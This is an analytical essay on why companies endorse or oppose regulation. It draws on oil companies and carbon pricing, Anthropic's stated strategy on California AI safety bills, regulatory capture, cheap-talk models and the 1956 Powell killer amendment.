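Political scientists have argued for decades about why businesses support laws that seem bad for them. Much of the argument concerns the American welfare state. Some employers backed Social Security in the 1930s, and some business groups accepted Medicare in the 1960s. Historians can read this as evidence that employers wanted these programs, or that they had given up on stopping them.

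*Big Oil and Climate Regulation* (Vormedal, Gulbrandsen and Skjærseth, 2020) summarizes both sides. In a 2002 study of business power in the making of the American welfare state, Jacob Hacker and Paul Pierson concluded that much of the apparent support was "strategic accommodation", in which employers who feared a radical reform endorsed a moderate one and hid their opposition to both. David Broockman argued in a 2012 article on Medicare that businesses have strong incentives to misstate what they want when they expect a law that will hurt them. On the other side, Peter Swenson saw no reason to assume that companies never seek profits through welfare laws and other progressive causes.

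An accommodating company ranks the status quo first, the moderate bill second and the radical bill last. A company making a tactical endorsement can have the same ranking but take the opposite public position, praising the radical bill to stop the moderate one. The two differ in what they expect. A company that thinks some law is coming will support the mildest version, while one that thinks it can still prevent any law may prefer to praise a bill that cannot pass. The same company could do both within a few years.

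Meckling (2015), in *Oppose, Support, or Hedge?*, presents a general theory that sorts firms by whether they expect a policy to help or hurt them and by how much pressure for regulation they perceive. A firm that expects to lose will oppose the policy if it sees little pressure and hedge if it sees a lot, usually by proposing a rule that would cost it less. A firm that expects to gain may support the policy or stay out of the debate. Meckling applied the theory to companies' behavior during the creation of the European Union's carbon market and concluded that hedging was becoming more common. Hedging and support look alike to a legislator while the pressure lasts.

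Companies can also hide support. The 2025 study *Breaking Ranks* describes "strategic opposition", in which a firm opposes an environmental policy because other members of its business coalition pressure it to. An AI developer that keeps quiet while its trade association attacks a bill may support the bill more than it says publicly.

Vormedal and her colleagues then tested the two explanations on eight oil companies, including ExxonMobil and BP. They examined the companies' gas production and statements to investors, and interviewed three managers at one of the companies. After the Paris climate agreement of 2015, all eight supported some form of carbon pricing. If this were accommodation, the companies should have faced the threat of a harsher policy. The researchers found no compelling evidence that the companies were feigning support, either to head off harsher policies or for other political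 reasons. They did find an economic motive. The companies had a growing stake in natural gas, and a moderate carbon price pushes power plants from coal to gas because gas burns cleaner.

This is good evidence that an oil company could want a carbon tax, but it is weaker evidence against the skeptics than it first appears, because a company can endorse a tax tactically even without a threat of harsher rules. A company risks least by endorsing a tax when no law of any kind is likely, which was roughly the position in Washington under President Trump. Investor statements are more persuasive than press releases on this point, since a company that misleads its shareholders can end up in court. But explaining how a company would profit from a tax still doesn't show that it worked to get one.

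The motive also depends on a moderate price, because a high enough price would hurt gas too. Genovese and Tvinnereim (2018), in *Who Opposes Climate Regulation?*, argue that when governments phase in a policy, companies may generally warm to it while it is lenient and turn against it as it tightens. Something like this may be happening in Europe. The EU gave its industries free carbon permits to protect them from foreign competition, and has since created a carbon charge on imports to replace that protection. Companies are now pressing to keep the free permits alongside the charge, according to Carbon Market Watch's *Climate hypocrisy* (2025). Carbon Market Watch campaigns for stricter climate policy, but its complaint is specific, and the companies' support for the import charge is probably real.

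### The companies that backed cap-and-trade

Exxon praised a carbon tax while opposing the bill that could pass, but several of its competitors did the reverse. In early 2007 the US Climate Action Partnership (USCAP), a coalition of large corporations and environmental organizations, called for a national cap-and-trade law. *Corporate Policy Preferences in the EU and the US* records that many observers saw the coalition's launch as a major change in corporate America's position. BP, Alcoa, Duke Energy and Caterpillar were members, and the oil company ConocoPhillips joined later that year.

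USCAP published draft legislation, which went well beyond a statement of principle. Kennard reports that Waxman and Markey modeled their bill directly on that draft, so USCAP's members had supported a specific text that became a rule that could pass. For a company that didn't mean it, this was much riskier than a speech like Tillerson's, which named no rate and no bill.

In February 2010 BP, ConocoPhillips and Caterpillar left the U.S. Climate Action Partnership. ConocoPhillips complained that the House climate bill treated refiners unfairly and neglected natural gas. It had a point about refiners, who would have received only about 2 percent of the permits for free, compared with roughly a third for the electricity sector. BP and Caterpillar said they could pursue their climate goals better on their own.

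The timing fits the accommodation theory. Democrats had lost their sixtieth Senate seat in January, and the bill's chances had dropped sharply. A company that had joined only because it expected a law would have had little reason to stay. Grumbach (2015), in *Polluting industries as climate protagonists*, a case study of the cap-and-trade fight, disagrees with scholars who assume that firms preferred market-based regulation to the status quo. On Grumbach's view, the companies had been trying to influence a law they did not want.

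The pressure hadn't disappeared, though, because a 2007 Supreme Court decision had opened the way for the Environmental Protection Agency to regulate greenhouse gases without a new law. Vormedal and her colleagues note that researchers have widely seen cap-and-trade as the cheaper option for companies facing such rules, so an accommodating company would have had some reason to keep supporting Congress's version. ConocoPhillips's complaint also suggests the simpler explanation that the company had wanted a cap-and-trade law but didn't like this one.

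Alcoa stayed in the coalition, and it is the member that would be a likely winner from the bill under Kennard's theory. So a coalition can contain companies with very different rankings, and the differences may not show until the members see who gets the free permits. Even then, an observer has to decide whether a company left because the text had become worse for it or because it no longer expected a law to pass.

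### BP and the carbon fee in Washington State

BP faced another carbon price in 2018, when Washington State voted on Initiative 1631, the measure on which Shell had wanted to appear neutral. It would have charged large emitters and fuel suppliers $15 per metric ton of carbon dioxide from 2020, rising by $2 a year plus inflation. The state would have spent the money on clean energy and other environmental programs. BP, which owned the state's largest refinery, gave about $13 million to the campaign against the measure, more than any other company. The opposition raised over $31 million, and about 56 percent of voters rejected the fee.

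BP said it still supported carbon pricing but that this measure was badly designed. It objected that the initiative exempted several of the state's largest emitters and left other state and local carbon regulations in place, so companies could have to both pay the fee and follow those regulations.

These objections fit a type 2 company, which sincerely wants the sweeping alternative but fights the passable rule. BP was then supporting the Climate Leadership Council's federal carbon tax, which Vormedal and colleagues describe as starting at $40 a ton, while fighting an initiative with a price less than half as high. This makes more sense if BP cared less about the price than about what it would get in exchange, since the federal plan would have removed regulations and the initiative would not. One of the BP emails that congressional investigators later published supports this reading, because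 its writer valued a carbon tax as a way to avoid a refinery rule.

A type 3 company, which likes the status quo best, could have raised the same objections, because an exemption for other emitters is a respectable complaint whatever the company's real motive. BP's spending is also evidence for the skeptics. It spent about thirteen times as much fighting the state fee as the $1 million it gave the council's lobbying arm to campaign for a federal tax. But the comparison is a little unfair, because the ballot measure was weeks from a binding vote, and any company will spend more on a decision it might lose in November than on one Congress may not make for a decade.

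The case is harder to interpret because nobody can amend a ballot initiative once its supporters have gathered their signatures. In a legislature, BP could have asked for an amendment ending the exemptions, and observers could have seen whether it then dropped its opposition. Here, voters had to accept or reject the text as written, so BP never had to reveal which changes would have satisfied it.

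In 2021 BP supported a cap-and-trade bill that passed the Washington legislature and took effect in 2023. The bill put a price on carbon in the same state and had a real chance of becoming law, so BP's support counts considerably against the theory that it wanted no carbon price anywhere. The new law did give refineries free permits, so BP's support shows that it preferred this design to the status quo, or at least to whatever else the legislature might have done. I think Type 2 is the better reading of BP in 2018, with odds of perhaps two to one.

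### Amodei's account of Anthropic's strategy

Amodei has explained Anthropic's political strategy at length, which oil companies rarely do with theirs. In early December 2026, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI wrote that Anthropic's leaders were good at saying sensible things about safety legislation, but that people should now judge the company by its actions. Amodei replied with a long post on X, which 凤凰网's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026) translates in full into Chinese.

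Amodei's main claim is that Anthropic has always sought the strongest safety bill that could pass. He dates the strategy to SB 1047 in 2024, when Anthropic concluded that the governor would almost certainly veto the bill unless at least one large AI company supported it or stayed neutral. Amodei says Anthropic didn't yet count as large, and the companies that did hated the bill far more than most legislation. So Anthropic tried to find a version that would soften their opposition, and stopped when further concessions would have left a bill it didn't think was worth supporting.

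He describes SB 53 similarly. Anthropic had worked on a stronger draft that became one input to the bill, but the bill's authors had to compromise so that at least one large company besides Anthropic could be neutral. Amodei says that passing SB 53 then made it possible to push for stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts, and that Anthropic played a key part in the Illinois law. In mid-2026 the company proposed mandatory testing and audits that could block a model's release, and Amodei says nobody had pressed it to do so.

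He says the criticism arose because much of this took place in private, so people outside the negotiations see a company accepting a weaker bill and assume it wanted one. He also says some safety advocates had lost touch with the real politics of SB 1047 and, by promoting an overly strong bill, unintentionally helped create the anti-regulation coalition that dominated the next two years. He adds that opponents of regulation attacked Anthropic too, and that one investor made what he calls mafia-style threats to get the company to oppose SB 1047 outright.

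The post also defends disagreements about what a good law looks like. Amodei's example is an agency with the power to block a model. He argues that the agency will be more careful if it has to justify its decisions in court. He thinks an agency with unlimited discretion may never develop a rigorous process and may end up approving more models, even though such a law sounds stricter.

### How much the defense explains

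Amodei describes a type 1 company, which accepts a weaker law as second best. Developers are usually suspected of praising a strong law in order to defeat a weak one, but Anthropic's critics mostly suspect that it likes the weak bill best and praises stronger ones for the credit. A company like that and a type 1 company would both support SB 53 and call it a good start.

Amodei's argument for backing "the strongest bill that can pass" relies on the developer's own estimate of what can pass. Suppose a legislator values a strong bill at 100 and a weak one at 30, and a developer says the strong bill has a 5 percent chance of passing and the weak one 60 percent. The weak bill then has an expected value of 18 and the strong one only 5, so compromise is the better choice. But if the strong bill's true chance is 25 percent, its expected value is 25 and compromise is a mistake. A developer that wanted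 the weak bill all along would give the pessimistic estimate, but so would an honest developer that happened to be pessimistic, and either could use Amodei's argument to justify supporting the weak bill.

The company's own position can also change those odds. If a bill needs one large company to be neutral, any large company can meet that condition itself. Amodei could fairly say in 2024 that Anthropic was too small. By September 2025, KQED was calling it the first *large* AI company to back SB 53, in *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. By the rule Amodei stated for SB 1047, that endorsement should have been enough, but in his account of SB 53, a bill needs one more company in addition to Anthropic. This change may be justified, since a governor could discount support from a company already known for wanting regulation. But if a bill always needs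 one more developer's agreement, the least willing developers determine how strong it can be, and the others can blame them.

The outcomes of the two California bills fit Amodei's theory but don't settle the question. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which the large companies opposed, and signed SB 53, which at least one of them could tolerate. But SB 53 also lacked SB 1047's liability clause, and KQED reported that Wiener wrote it to match the findings of a working group Newsom had set up after the veto. Newsom might have signed it whatever the companies thought.

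Amodei's point about courts and agencies could be abused in the same way, because a company could defend almost any softening of a bill by saying that what sounds lenient is really strict. But his point is at least specific, so a legislator can ask people who have worked at regulatory agencies whether judicial review made them more careful or just slower, and can compare the answer with the emergency powers in the FRONTIER Act.

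The best evidence for Anthropic's sincerity comes from states where it didn't need an excuse. A company that wanted only weak rules could have stopped after SB 53 and would have had no reason to ask for more in Tennessee or Utah. If legislators there confirm that Anthropic sought stronger provisions than California's, that would be stronger evidence than anything in the post. Kennard's argument still applies, and Anthropic might want those rules because they would burden its rivals, but even then its support would be sincere.

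Amodei's position on preemption also suggests sincerity. He wrote that federal preemption should serve mainly as a floor, whereas a developer that wanted a federal law only to escape state laws would ask for a ceiling. However, the federal draft that leaked from Anthropic in October contained preemption language that Amodei now calls too broad, and he says he never read it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replies that people who receive a draft bill will take it as what the sender is asking for.

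Anthropic has also made commitments that others can check. Amodei promised that the company would support five measures from his November 30 essay: internal risk assessments, mandatory testing and audits, outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's, waiting periods to slow AI's role in building its successors, and the power to hold back a dangerous model. The essay met a chilly reception outside the company, according to Terry (2026) in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, so for now the full package looks like a sweeping alternative. Parts of it may become passable in the new Congress, which could revive stalled legislation, as Stanton (2026) noted in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. If a bill with two or three of the measures comes up for a vote, Anthropic will have to say whether it supports the bill or would rather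 wait for the rest.

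## The case that motive is the wrong question

Some critics reject the assumption that a sincere endorsement should count in a company's favor, which skeptics and defenders share even though they disagree about what companies want. These critics argue that a developer may truly want a sweeping rule because it would shut out competitors. Another group thinks outsiders can rarely establish what a company wants, so officials should judge the proposal and ignore who endorses it.

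### When a company wants the rule too much

*Regulatory capture* happens when an industry, or its dominant company, gains control over the rules that are supposed to restrain it. The economist George Stigler gave the idea its modern form in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), arguing that industries often seek regulation and that it then works mainly for their benefit. Capture may happen over years, as an agency's staff come to rely on companies for information and future jobs. It can also happen much faster, when a company helps write a rule that its smaller competitors can't afford to follow, and this is what critics of AI developers usually mean by the term.

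On November 30, 2026, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which set out a five-part plan for federal legislation that Anthropic has since promised to support. The same day, David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called the plan obvious regulatory capture. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, quote him as saying that it imposes "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially labs with a single family of models to check. He said it wouldn't work for the many small custom models that businesses now use.

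If compliance cost every developer a fixed $30 million a year, a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.06 percent of it, and one with $100 million would spend 30 percent.

The critics also point to a motive. Doescher (2026), in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, argues that unless Anthropic's revenue keeps accelerating, the company needs AI to remain an "effective oligopoly". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar accusation in 2025 after Anthropic publicized a cyberattack that used AI. According to Fortune (2025), he told Senator Chris Murphy that Murphy was "being played by people who want regulatory capture", and said their aim was to restrict open-source models. Meta also had an interest, since it had released many of its own models openly.

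Some people who worry about regulatory capture still support regulation. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, calls Trump a fool for saying no regulation is needed, but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

The managers don't have to be cynical for this to happen. Amodei's essay describes a "Race to the Top", in which one company's responsible practices attract staff and customers until its competitors copy them. Amodei says this works better if the responsible company leads, and admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. A manager who believes this could honestly regard a rule that protects the company's lead as good for the public, and might never notice a conflict of interest. Such a manager would pass any test of sincerity, so a legislator who scrutinizes sincere allies less closely could end up with a rule that mostly protects the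 leading company.

### Who would pay for the rule

Amodei rejects the charge of regulatory capture. While working on SB 1047 in 2024, he read some public choice theory, the branch of economics that studies how politicians and interest groups pursue their own ends. In the December post that 凤凰网 translated, he concludes that capture is real in some industries but that the way critics apply it to AI makes almost no sense, though he doesn't explain why. In another exchange on X, he called equating regulation with capture and concentrated power "an overly simplified picture of the world", and noted that many people outside Silicon Valley see regulation as a check on companies. They do, but that doesn't show whether a particular rule would check Anthropic.

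The exemptions for small developers are a better reply. Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly asked legislators to exempt smaller companies that aren't working at the frontier. Anthropic's mid-2026 framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would cover a model only if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and its developer either earns more than $500 million from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development. New York's RAISE Act also has a $500 million revenue threshold, and the FRONTIER Act reserves its licensed verifiers for the very largest developers.

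Sacks objects that a cutoff of 10²⁵ operations would cover developers of much less capable systems, since leading models use about 10²⁷, a hundred times more, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). This is a fair criticism of the compute threshold alone. But Anthropic's framework also has a company-size test, so a startup with $20 million in revenue and a modest research budget would fall outside it however much computing it used. Sacks's objection becomes serious if a legislator copies the compute threshold without the company-size test.

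The number of companies that could build a frontier model even without regulation also matters. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) put it at five to ten in the United States, because development costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. A startup that can't raise that much couldn't build a frontier model even if it didn't have to pay for an audit.

The exemptions don't protect a company just above the threshold, though. If compliance costs $30 million, a developer with $600 million in revenue spends 5 percent of its revenue on it, about eighty times the share the $50 billion company spends. A developer of that size is also more likely than a tiny startup to become a serious rival to the leaders. Duties that grow with a company's size, as in the FRONTIER Act, reduce this problem.

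Exempting small developers may also leave some of the danger unregulated. VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, particularly those that people can download and customize until few safeguards remain. A legislator who grants the exemption to answer Sacks will have a harder time answering those advocates.

The capture argument is stronger against rules with high fixed costs than against rules whose costs rise with company size. Anthropic's framework includes civil penalties tied to global annual revenue, which would cost a large company more than a small one for the same violation. According to Amodei, every large company hated SB 1047, the bill with the liability clause. If sweeping rules reliably protected the leading companies, at least some of them should have liked it. The charge of capture therefore has to be made clause by clause, because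 it may hold for an audit requirement but fail for the penalties in the same bill.

A rule can be good even if it enriches its supporters. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle used the example of laws that closed liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported them for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported them because they could sell more liquor. The bootleggers sincerely wanted the laws, but their support didn't make the laws good or bad. Similarly, if an audit requirement keeps a careless developer off the market, a careful competitor will profit and the public may well be safer.

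### Judging the text instead

Some people conclude that officials should ignore motive and judge a proposal by what it says and what it would do. One reason is that a company is made up of people whose intentions may differ. At ExxonMobil, a lobbyist and the chief executive gave different accounts of why the company supported a carbon tax, and congressional subpoenas didn't settle which account was right.

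Anthropic's leaked draft bill raises the same difficulty. Amodei writes that congressional offices asked for the company's framework in legislative form, and that he told his team to write it because he wanted to show that Anthropic was serious. He never read the result, which had a broader preemption clause than he says he wanted. Anthropic's position could be what its chief executive intended or what its policy staff gave to Congress. Employees disagree about larger questions too. VandeHei and Allen report that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI think their strongest internal models can no longer be safely released, and that some want to stop training new ones.

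The text of a proposal is much easier to examine than the motive behind it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines OpenAI's federal plan and finds that OpenAI specified preemption far more fully than the methods for measuring risk, the definitions of thresholds or the institutions that would assess models. Policymakers would have to build much of what the plan needs to work. That criticism is useful whether or not OpenAI meant to get preemption first and leave the rest for later. The imbalance could also be innocent, since a preemption clause is easy to draft and the science of measuring AI risk is unfinished.

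Hashim read Anthropic's draft in a similar way and concluded that it would arguably make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder. He also thought the company's business interests had won out over its safety concerns, while Amodei blames mistakes in execution. A legislator deciding whether to introduce the draft wouldn't need to know who was right, because courts would apply the same words either way if Congress passed it.

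### Why costless statements say so little

Economists have another reason for giving endorsements little weight. They use the term *cheap talk* for statements that a speaker can make without giving anything up, that bind nobody and that can't be checked at the time. Cheap talk can still be informative when the speaker and the listener want the same thing. A driver who flashes headlights to show which way they will swerve has no reason to lie, since neither driver wants a collision.

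Suppose a legislator will shelve a state bill if she thinks a developer will work hard for a federal one. Some developers would work hard for the federal bill and others would do nothing, but all of them want the state bill shelved. Every developer therefore promises to work hard, so she learns nothing from the promises.

Usually the two sides disagree only partly. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analyzed this case in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In a simple version of their model, a developer knows how dangerous its technology is, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the legislator thinks every level is equally likely. The legislator wants the rule's strictness to match the danger exactly, while the developer wants it to be slightly laxer, by an amount *b*. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the rule and its own ideal.

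The developer can't credibly report an exact number, because the legislator would expect it to shade the number down. If *b* is below ¼, however, it can still credibly say either "low" or "high". It says "high" only when the danger is above

cutoff = ½ + 2*b*.

With *b* at 0.1, the cutoff is 0.7. The legislator responds to "low" with a rule of 0.35 and to "high" with 0.85, the midpoints of the two ranges. A developer facing a danger of exactly 0.7 would like a rule of 0.6, and the two possible rules are equally far from that, so it has no reason to lie. If *b* rises to 0.3, the cutoff would have to be above 1. The developer would then say "low" whatever the danger, and the legislator would ignore it and set the rule at 0.5.

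The result changes if the developer gains from strict rules, as the capture critics believe. With a bias of 0.1 toward strictness, the cutoff moves down to 0.3, and the legislator responds to "high" with a rule of only 0.65. The legislator should respond more strongly to the same warning when it comes from a company that prefers a lax rule. So even a legislator who cares only about the danger needs some idea of what the company stands to gain.

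Much of what developers said on November 30 bound them to very little. Besides Amodei's essay, VandeHei and Allen list a memo by OpenAI's founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman that called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a British call for a global pact to keep humans in control. In an interview that week, Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman said there was "no path forward without regulation". A company could take any of these positions without committing itself to a bill. Eleven weeks after Amodei published his first appeal in September, there were no new laws.

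A statement is more informative when the speaker gives something up to make it believable. Anthropic says it recently pushed back its release schedule and delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. If so, it gave up time in a competitive market, which is decent evidence that its managers take the danger seriously. It is weaker evidence of which of two bills they would prefer, because a company that has slowed down has another reason to want its rivals slowed down.

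### What an official still needs to predict

If the only question is whether a proposal is good, its text and likely effects should decide the answer, because a company's motives for drafting or praising a bill don't make the bill good or bad. But officials also use endorsements to predict what a company will do next. A bill's author may want to know whether a developer will testify at the next hearing, accept an amendment it dislikes, or urge the governor to sign.

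Suppose a bill's author values it at 100 with an audit clause and at 60 without one, and gives it a 30 percent chance of passing. A developer offers to campaign for the bill if she removes the clause, which would raise the chance to 60 percent. Keeping the clause has an expected value of 30. Removing it has an expected value of 36 if the developer keeps its promise, but only 18 if the developer does nothing. She should agree only if the chance that the developer will follow through is more than two in three. She can't estimate that chance from the bill's text, because the amended bill is identical in both cases.

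Something similar happened when Anthropic tried to make SB 1047 acceptable to the other large companies. Amodei says he drafted several alternative structures for the bill and wrote most of the letter proposing amendments. He thinks the effort nearly succeeded. After it failed, he called the governor to repeat Anthropic's cautious support. A bill's author considering such amendments would have wanted to know in advance which companies would come around and which would stay opposed regardless.

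Looking at a company's past behavior instead of its motives, as a critic might suggest, would make little difference in practice. A company's ranking of the outcomes is mainly a prediction of what it will choose, and its past choices are the best evidence for that ranking. This holds even if its staff disagree about everything, because somebody still decides whether to send a witness and where to spend the lobbying budget.

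Even the effects of a rule can be hard to judge from its text. If Amodei is right that having to answer to a court makes an agency stricter, a clause that sounds lenient may not be. He adds that Anthropic's experience of training and releasing models helps it foresee how a bill would work in practice, including any perverse incentives. He concedes that the company isn't free of bias and asks safety advocates not to dismiss its views reflexively.

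This is a reasonable request, but it brings back the problem of cheap talk. The people who know most about how a testing rule would work are often the people it would bind, and legislative staff may have no way to check what they say. How much staff should believe a developer then depends partly on whether it would profit from leniency. Staff can partly solve this by also asking people with different interests, such as a startup and a safety group, because the developer's motive hardly matters if both agree with it.

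## How a stronger proposal can defeat a bill, and how often it has

Whatever a company wants, its praise for a stronger rule matters to a bill's author only if it can lose the bill votes. Political scientists have worked out how this can happen when the stronger rule is an amendment, but they have found very few cases in decades of congressional votes. They could search only the bills that reached a vote, though, and a company's endorsement may do most of its damage before then.

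### How a bill with 65 supporters can lose

Suppose a legislature has 100 members, and most of them would vote for an AI safety bill. One member proposes an amendment to make it much stricter. The legislature votes first on the amendment, then on the bill, whether or not it was amended. If the bill fails, there is no law.

| Group | Members | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasts | 35 | Amended bill, plain bill, no law |
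| Moderates | 30 | Plain bill, no law, amended bill |
| Opponents | 35 | No law first |

Without the amendment, the bill would pass 65 to 35, so the opponents can't stop it by voting no. If they instead join the enthusiasts in voting for the amendment, it passes 70 to 30. The moderates would rather have no law than the stricter bill, so they join the opponents on the final vote and the bill fails, 35 to 65.

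The enthusiasts could have prevented this by voting against the amendment, even though they like it. If all of them did, the amendment would fail 35 to 65, and the plain bill would then pass 65 to 35. Even 21 of the 35 could defeat the amendment, 51 to 49. This is called sophisticated voting, and in theory it always works against a killer amendment if enough members can foresee the outcome.

*In Search of Killer Amendments in the Modern Congress*, by Finocchiaro and Jenkins, sets three conditions for a killer amendment. A majority must prefer the original bill to no law, a majority must adopt the amendment, and a majority must then prefer no law to the amended bill. Without the first majority, the bill would have failed anyway. If the amended bill passes, opponents who backed the amendment have helped enact the stricter version.

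The table doesn't give the opponents' second choice, which matters. If they prefer the amended bill to the plain one because the amendment adds something they care about, they can vote for it honestly, and the majority's preferences run in a circle: the plain bill beats no law, no law beats the amended bill, and the amended bill beats the plain one. If they think the amended bill is the worst of the three, they have to vote for something they hate and trust their colleagues to reject it later. Scholars call this "ends against the middle", because the two extremes combine against the moderates.

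An amendment that only makes an AI bill stricter fits the second description, since it gives opponents of regulation nothing to like. If everyone votes honestly on such an amendment, it fails 35 to 65 and the plain bill survives. The opponents' trick is also risky because, like a tactical endorsement, it makes sense only if the stricter version is unlikely to pass.

Opponents who don't want to take that risk can look for a second issue that divides the bill's supporters. The political scientist William Riker, who made the study of such maneuvers famous, called the skill "heresthetics". In his best-known example, a school bill that the House rejected in 1956, the second issue was racial segregation.

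### Votes that members have to explain at home

Denzau, Riker and Shepsle (1985), in *Farquharson and Fenno*, explained why killer amendments sometimes succeed even though the enthusiasts could vote them down. In the chamber only the result matters, so a member should vote in whatever way leads to the best one. But voters at home also reward or punish the position a member takes, and they may never hear about the result the member was trying to bring about. The member therefore has to guess both how colleagues will vote and what constituents think, and weigh the two.

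Suppose, with invented numbers, that an enthusiast values saving the plain bill at 10 points, and that she loses 1 point with her voters if she votes against the stricter amendment, because her next challenger will say she voted against safety. If she knows her vote will decide the matter, she should vote against the amendment. If she thinks there is only a one-in-twenty chance of that, voting against it gains her half a point on average and loses her a full point, so she votes for it. If 16 of the 35 enthusiasts reason this way, the amendment passes 51 to 49 and the bill fails, though all 16 wanted the bill to pass.

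She could try to explain the procedure to her voters, but how hard that is depends on the subject. Finocchiaro and Jenkins, drawing on earlier work, expect a killer amendment to succeed when the issue matters a great deal to voters, makes sense to them at once even if they know little about politics, and splits the majority party. A member can safely cast a strange-looking vote on the reporting deadline for AI incidents, which few constituents will notice, but would find it harder to explain one on segregation or abortion.

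### The Powell amendment

In 1956 the House considered a bill to spend $1.6 billion on 300,000 classrooms over four years. Time magazine called the need for them desperate. The Supreme Court had ruled against school segregation two years earlier, but southern states were resisting. Adam Clayton Powell Jr., a Black Democrat from Harlem, had vowed to attach a rider to every education bill. The rider, which he had worded with help from the civil-rights organization NAACP, would deny federal money to schools that remained segregated.

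Many members agreed with Powell but thought the rider would defeat the bill, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Uphill Battle for Civil Rights on Capitol Hill*. One was William Dawson of Chicago, then the longest-serving Black member of the House. Powell urged northern Democrats not to let the party's southern wing block the bill. He told the House that without desegregation, the world would see "a nation of pretense and preachments but not practices".

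On July 5 the House adopted the amendment by 225 votes to 192 (Voteview, *84th Congress > House > Vote 122*). It then rejected the amended bill, 194 to 224. The amendment would have failed if 17 of its supporters had voted against it, and the amended bill would have passed if 16 of its opponents had voted for it. Dawson said that the defeat had "vindicated my judgement".

In Riker's reading, a majority of the House wanted federal aid for schools, but the desegregation amendment kept them from getting it. The groups roughly match those in the table. Northern Democrats wanted both the money and desegregation. Many southern Democrats wanted the money but would rather go without it than accept the condition. Conservative Republicans opposed federal aid to schools altogether, so they could vote for the amendment and then against the bill.

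Riker gave two explanations of the 1956 school aid vote. In the first, according to Mackie (2003) in *Assuming irrational actors*, either the House's preferences really were cyclical or opponents of school aid had voted strategically to make them look cyclical. In the second, he dropped the cycle, revised his estimates of what members wanted, and argued that northern Democrats hadn't saved the bill because their voters wouldn't have tolerated a vote against desegregation. He made this argument with Denzau and Shepsle, who pointed out that some members apparently did vote strategically in 1956 while others who could have done so did not.

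Powell plainly wanted desegregation and wasn't looking for an excuse to stop the government from building schools, so his support for the stronger bill wasn't tactical in the sense used here. If his amendment killed the bill, it did so even though Powell was sincere, probably with the help of some insincere votes. A bill's author who is satisfied that a stronger proposal is sincere therefore still has to ask whether it will defeat her bill.

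### Did the school bill have a majority to lose?

The main challenge to Riker concerns the first of the three conditions. Keith Krehbiel and Douglas Rivers argued in 1990 that he had no good reason to assume that a majority supported the school bill before Powell amended it. Later critics, including Mackie, agreed. The dispute is mostly about the southern Democrats. If most of them opposed federal aid anyway, the bill would have lost without Powell's amendment.

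The recorded votes can't show whether the amendment killed the bill, because the House never voted on the plain bill. In the example of 100 legislators, suppose only 10 of the 30 moderates really prefer the plain bill to no law. The other 20 want no law but think the amended bill would be even worse. The plain bill would now lose 45 to 55, but the recorded votes would be the same as before, with the amendment passing 70 to 30 and the amended bill failing 35 to 65.

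However, party leaders had asked members beforehand in a *whip count*, a private poll taken before an important vote that sorts a party's members into "yes", "leaning yes", "undecided" and similar groups. *Growing the Vote* (Evans, 2011) describes how leaders gather these counts and keep them secret, since members wouldn't speak freely if their answers might reach opponents or voters. In 2003 Evans and three colleagues published the count for the school bill. Enough southern Democrats had answered "yes" or "leaning yes" on the plain bill that it would have passed easily. Finocchiaro and Jenkins consider this solid support for Riker.

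It is the best evidence available, since it records what members said about the plain bill before the amendment changed what they were voting on, but it isn't a vote. A southern member who expected Powell's rider to pass could safely have told the leadership he was "leaning yes" because he thought he would never have to vote for the plain bill.

A year later the House faced the same choice. Mackie writes that the members who had failed to vote strategically in 1956 now did so by voting against the desegregation amendment, and a chronology in the Clarence Mitchell Papers records that the House defeated it. The school bill died anyway when its opponents struck the enacting clause, the opening words a bill needs to have legal force.

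Mackie thinks the 1957 vote refutes Riker's second version, because members whose voters supposedly wouldn't let them oppose the amendment opposed it anyway. I find this a little too strong. The 1956 vote came four months before a general election and the 1957 vote more than a year before the next one, so opposing the amendment may have been less risky in 1957. Members had also seen the bill defeated in 1956 after they let the amendment through. But the bill's second defeat, with no rider attached, makes it more plausible that school aid had less support than Riker thought.

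In May 1960 the House adopted another Powell amendment to another school construction bill, by 218 to 181 according to Voteview. That bill isn't on Finocchiaro and Jenkins's list of bills that the House amended and then defeated. Much the same rider can apparently defeat one bill but not another, depending on who is in the chamber that year.

### Five reasons to vote for a rider

By 1961 Powell chaired the House education committee and had decided not to offer his own amendment. But in the Senate, Prescott Bush, a Connecticut Republican, proposed a desegregation rider to that year's school-aid bill. Edmund Muskie, a Maine Democrat who supported both school aid and integration, opposed the rider. Muskie (1961), *Debate on S.1021, Federal Aid to Education Bill, Bush Amendment*, lists the kinds of senator who might vote for it.

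Some sincerely thought the rider was a good way to advance integration, and others sincerely feared that money without conditions would delay it. Others opposed school aid and saw the rider as a way to stop the bill, or opposed both causes and hoped to defeat them together. The last group expected the rider to fail and saw "a delightful opportunity" to make Democrats who favored integration vote against it. Sixty-five years later, this is still a good list of the motives for supporting a stronger proposal. The last motive is easy to overlook. Supporters with this motive can succeed in embarrassing their opponents even if the rider fails and the bill passes.

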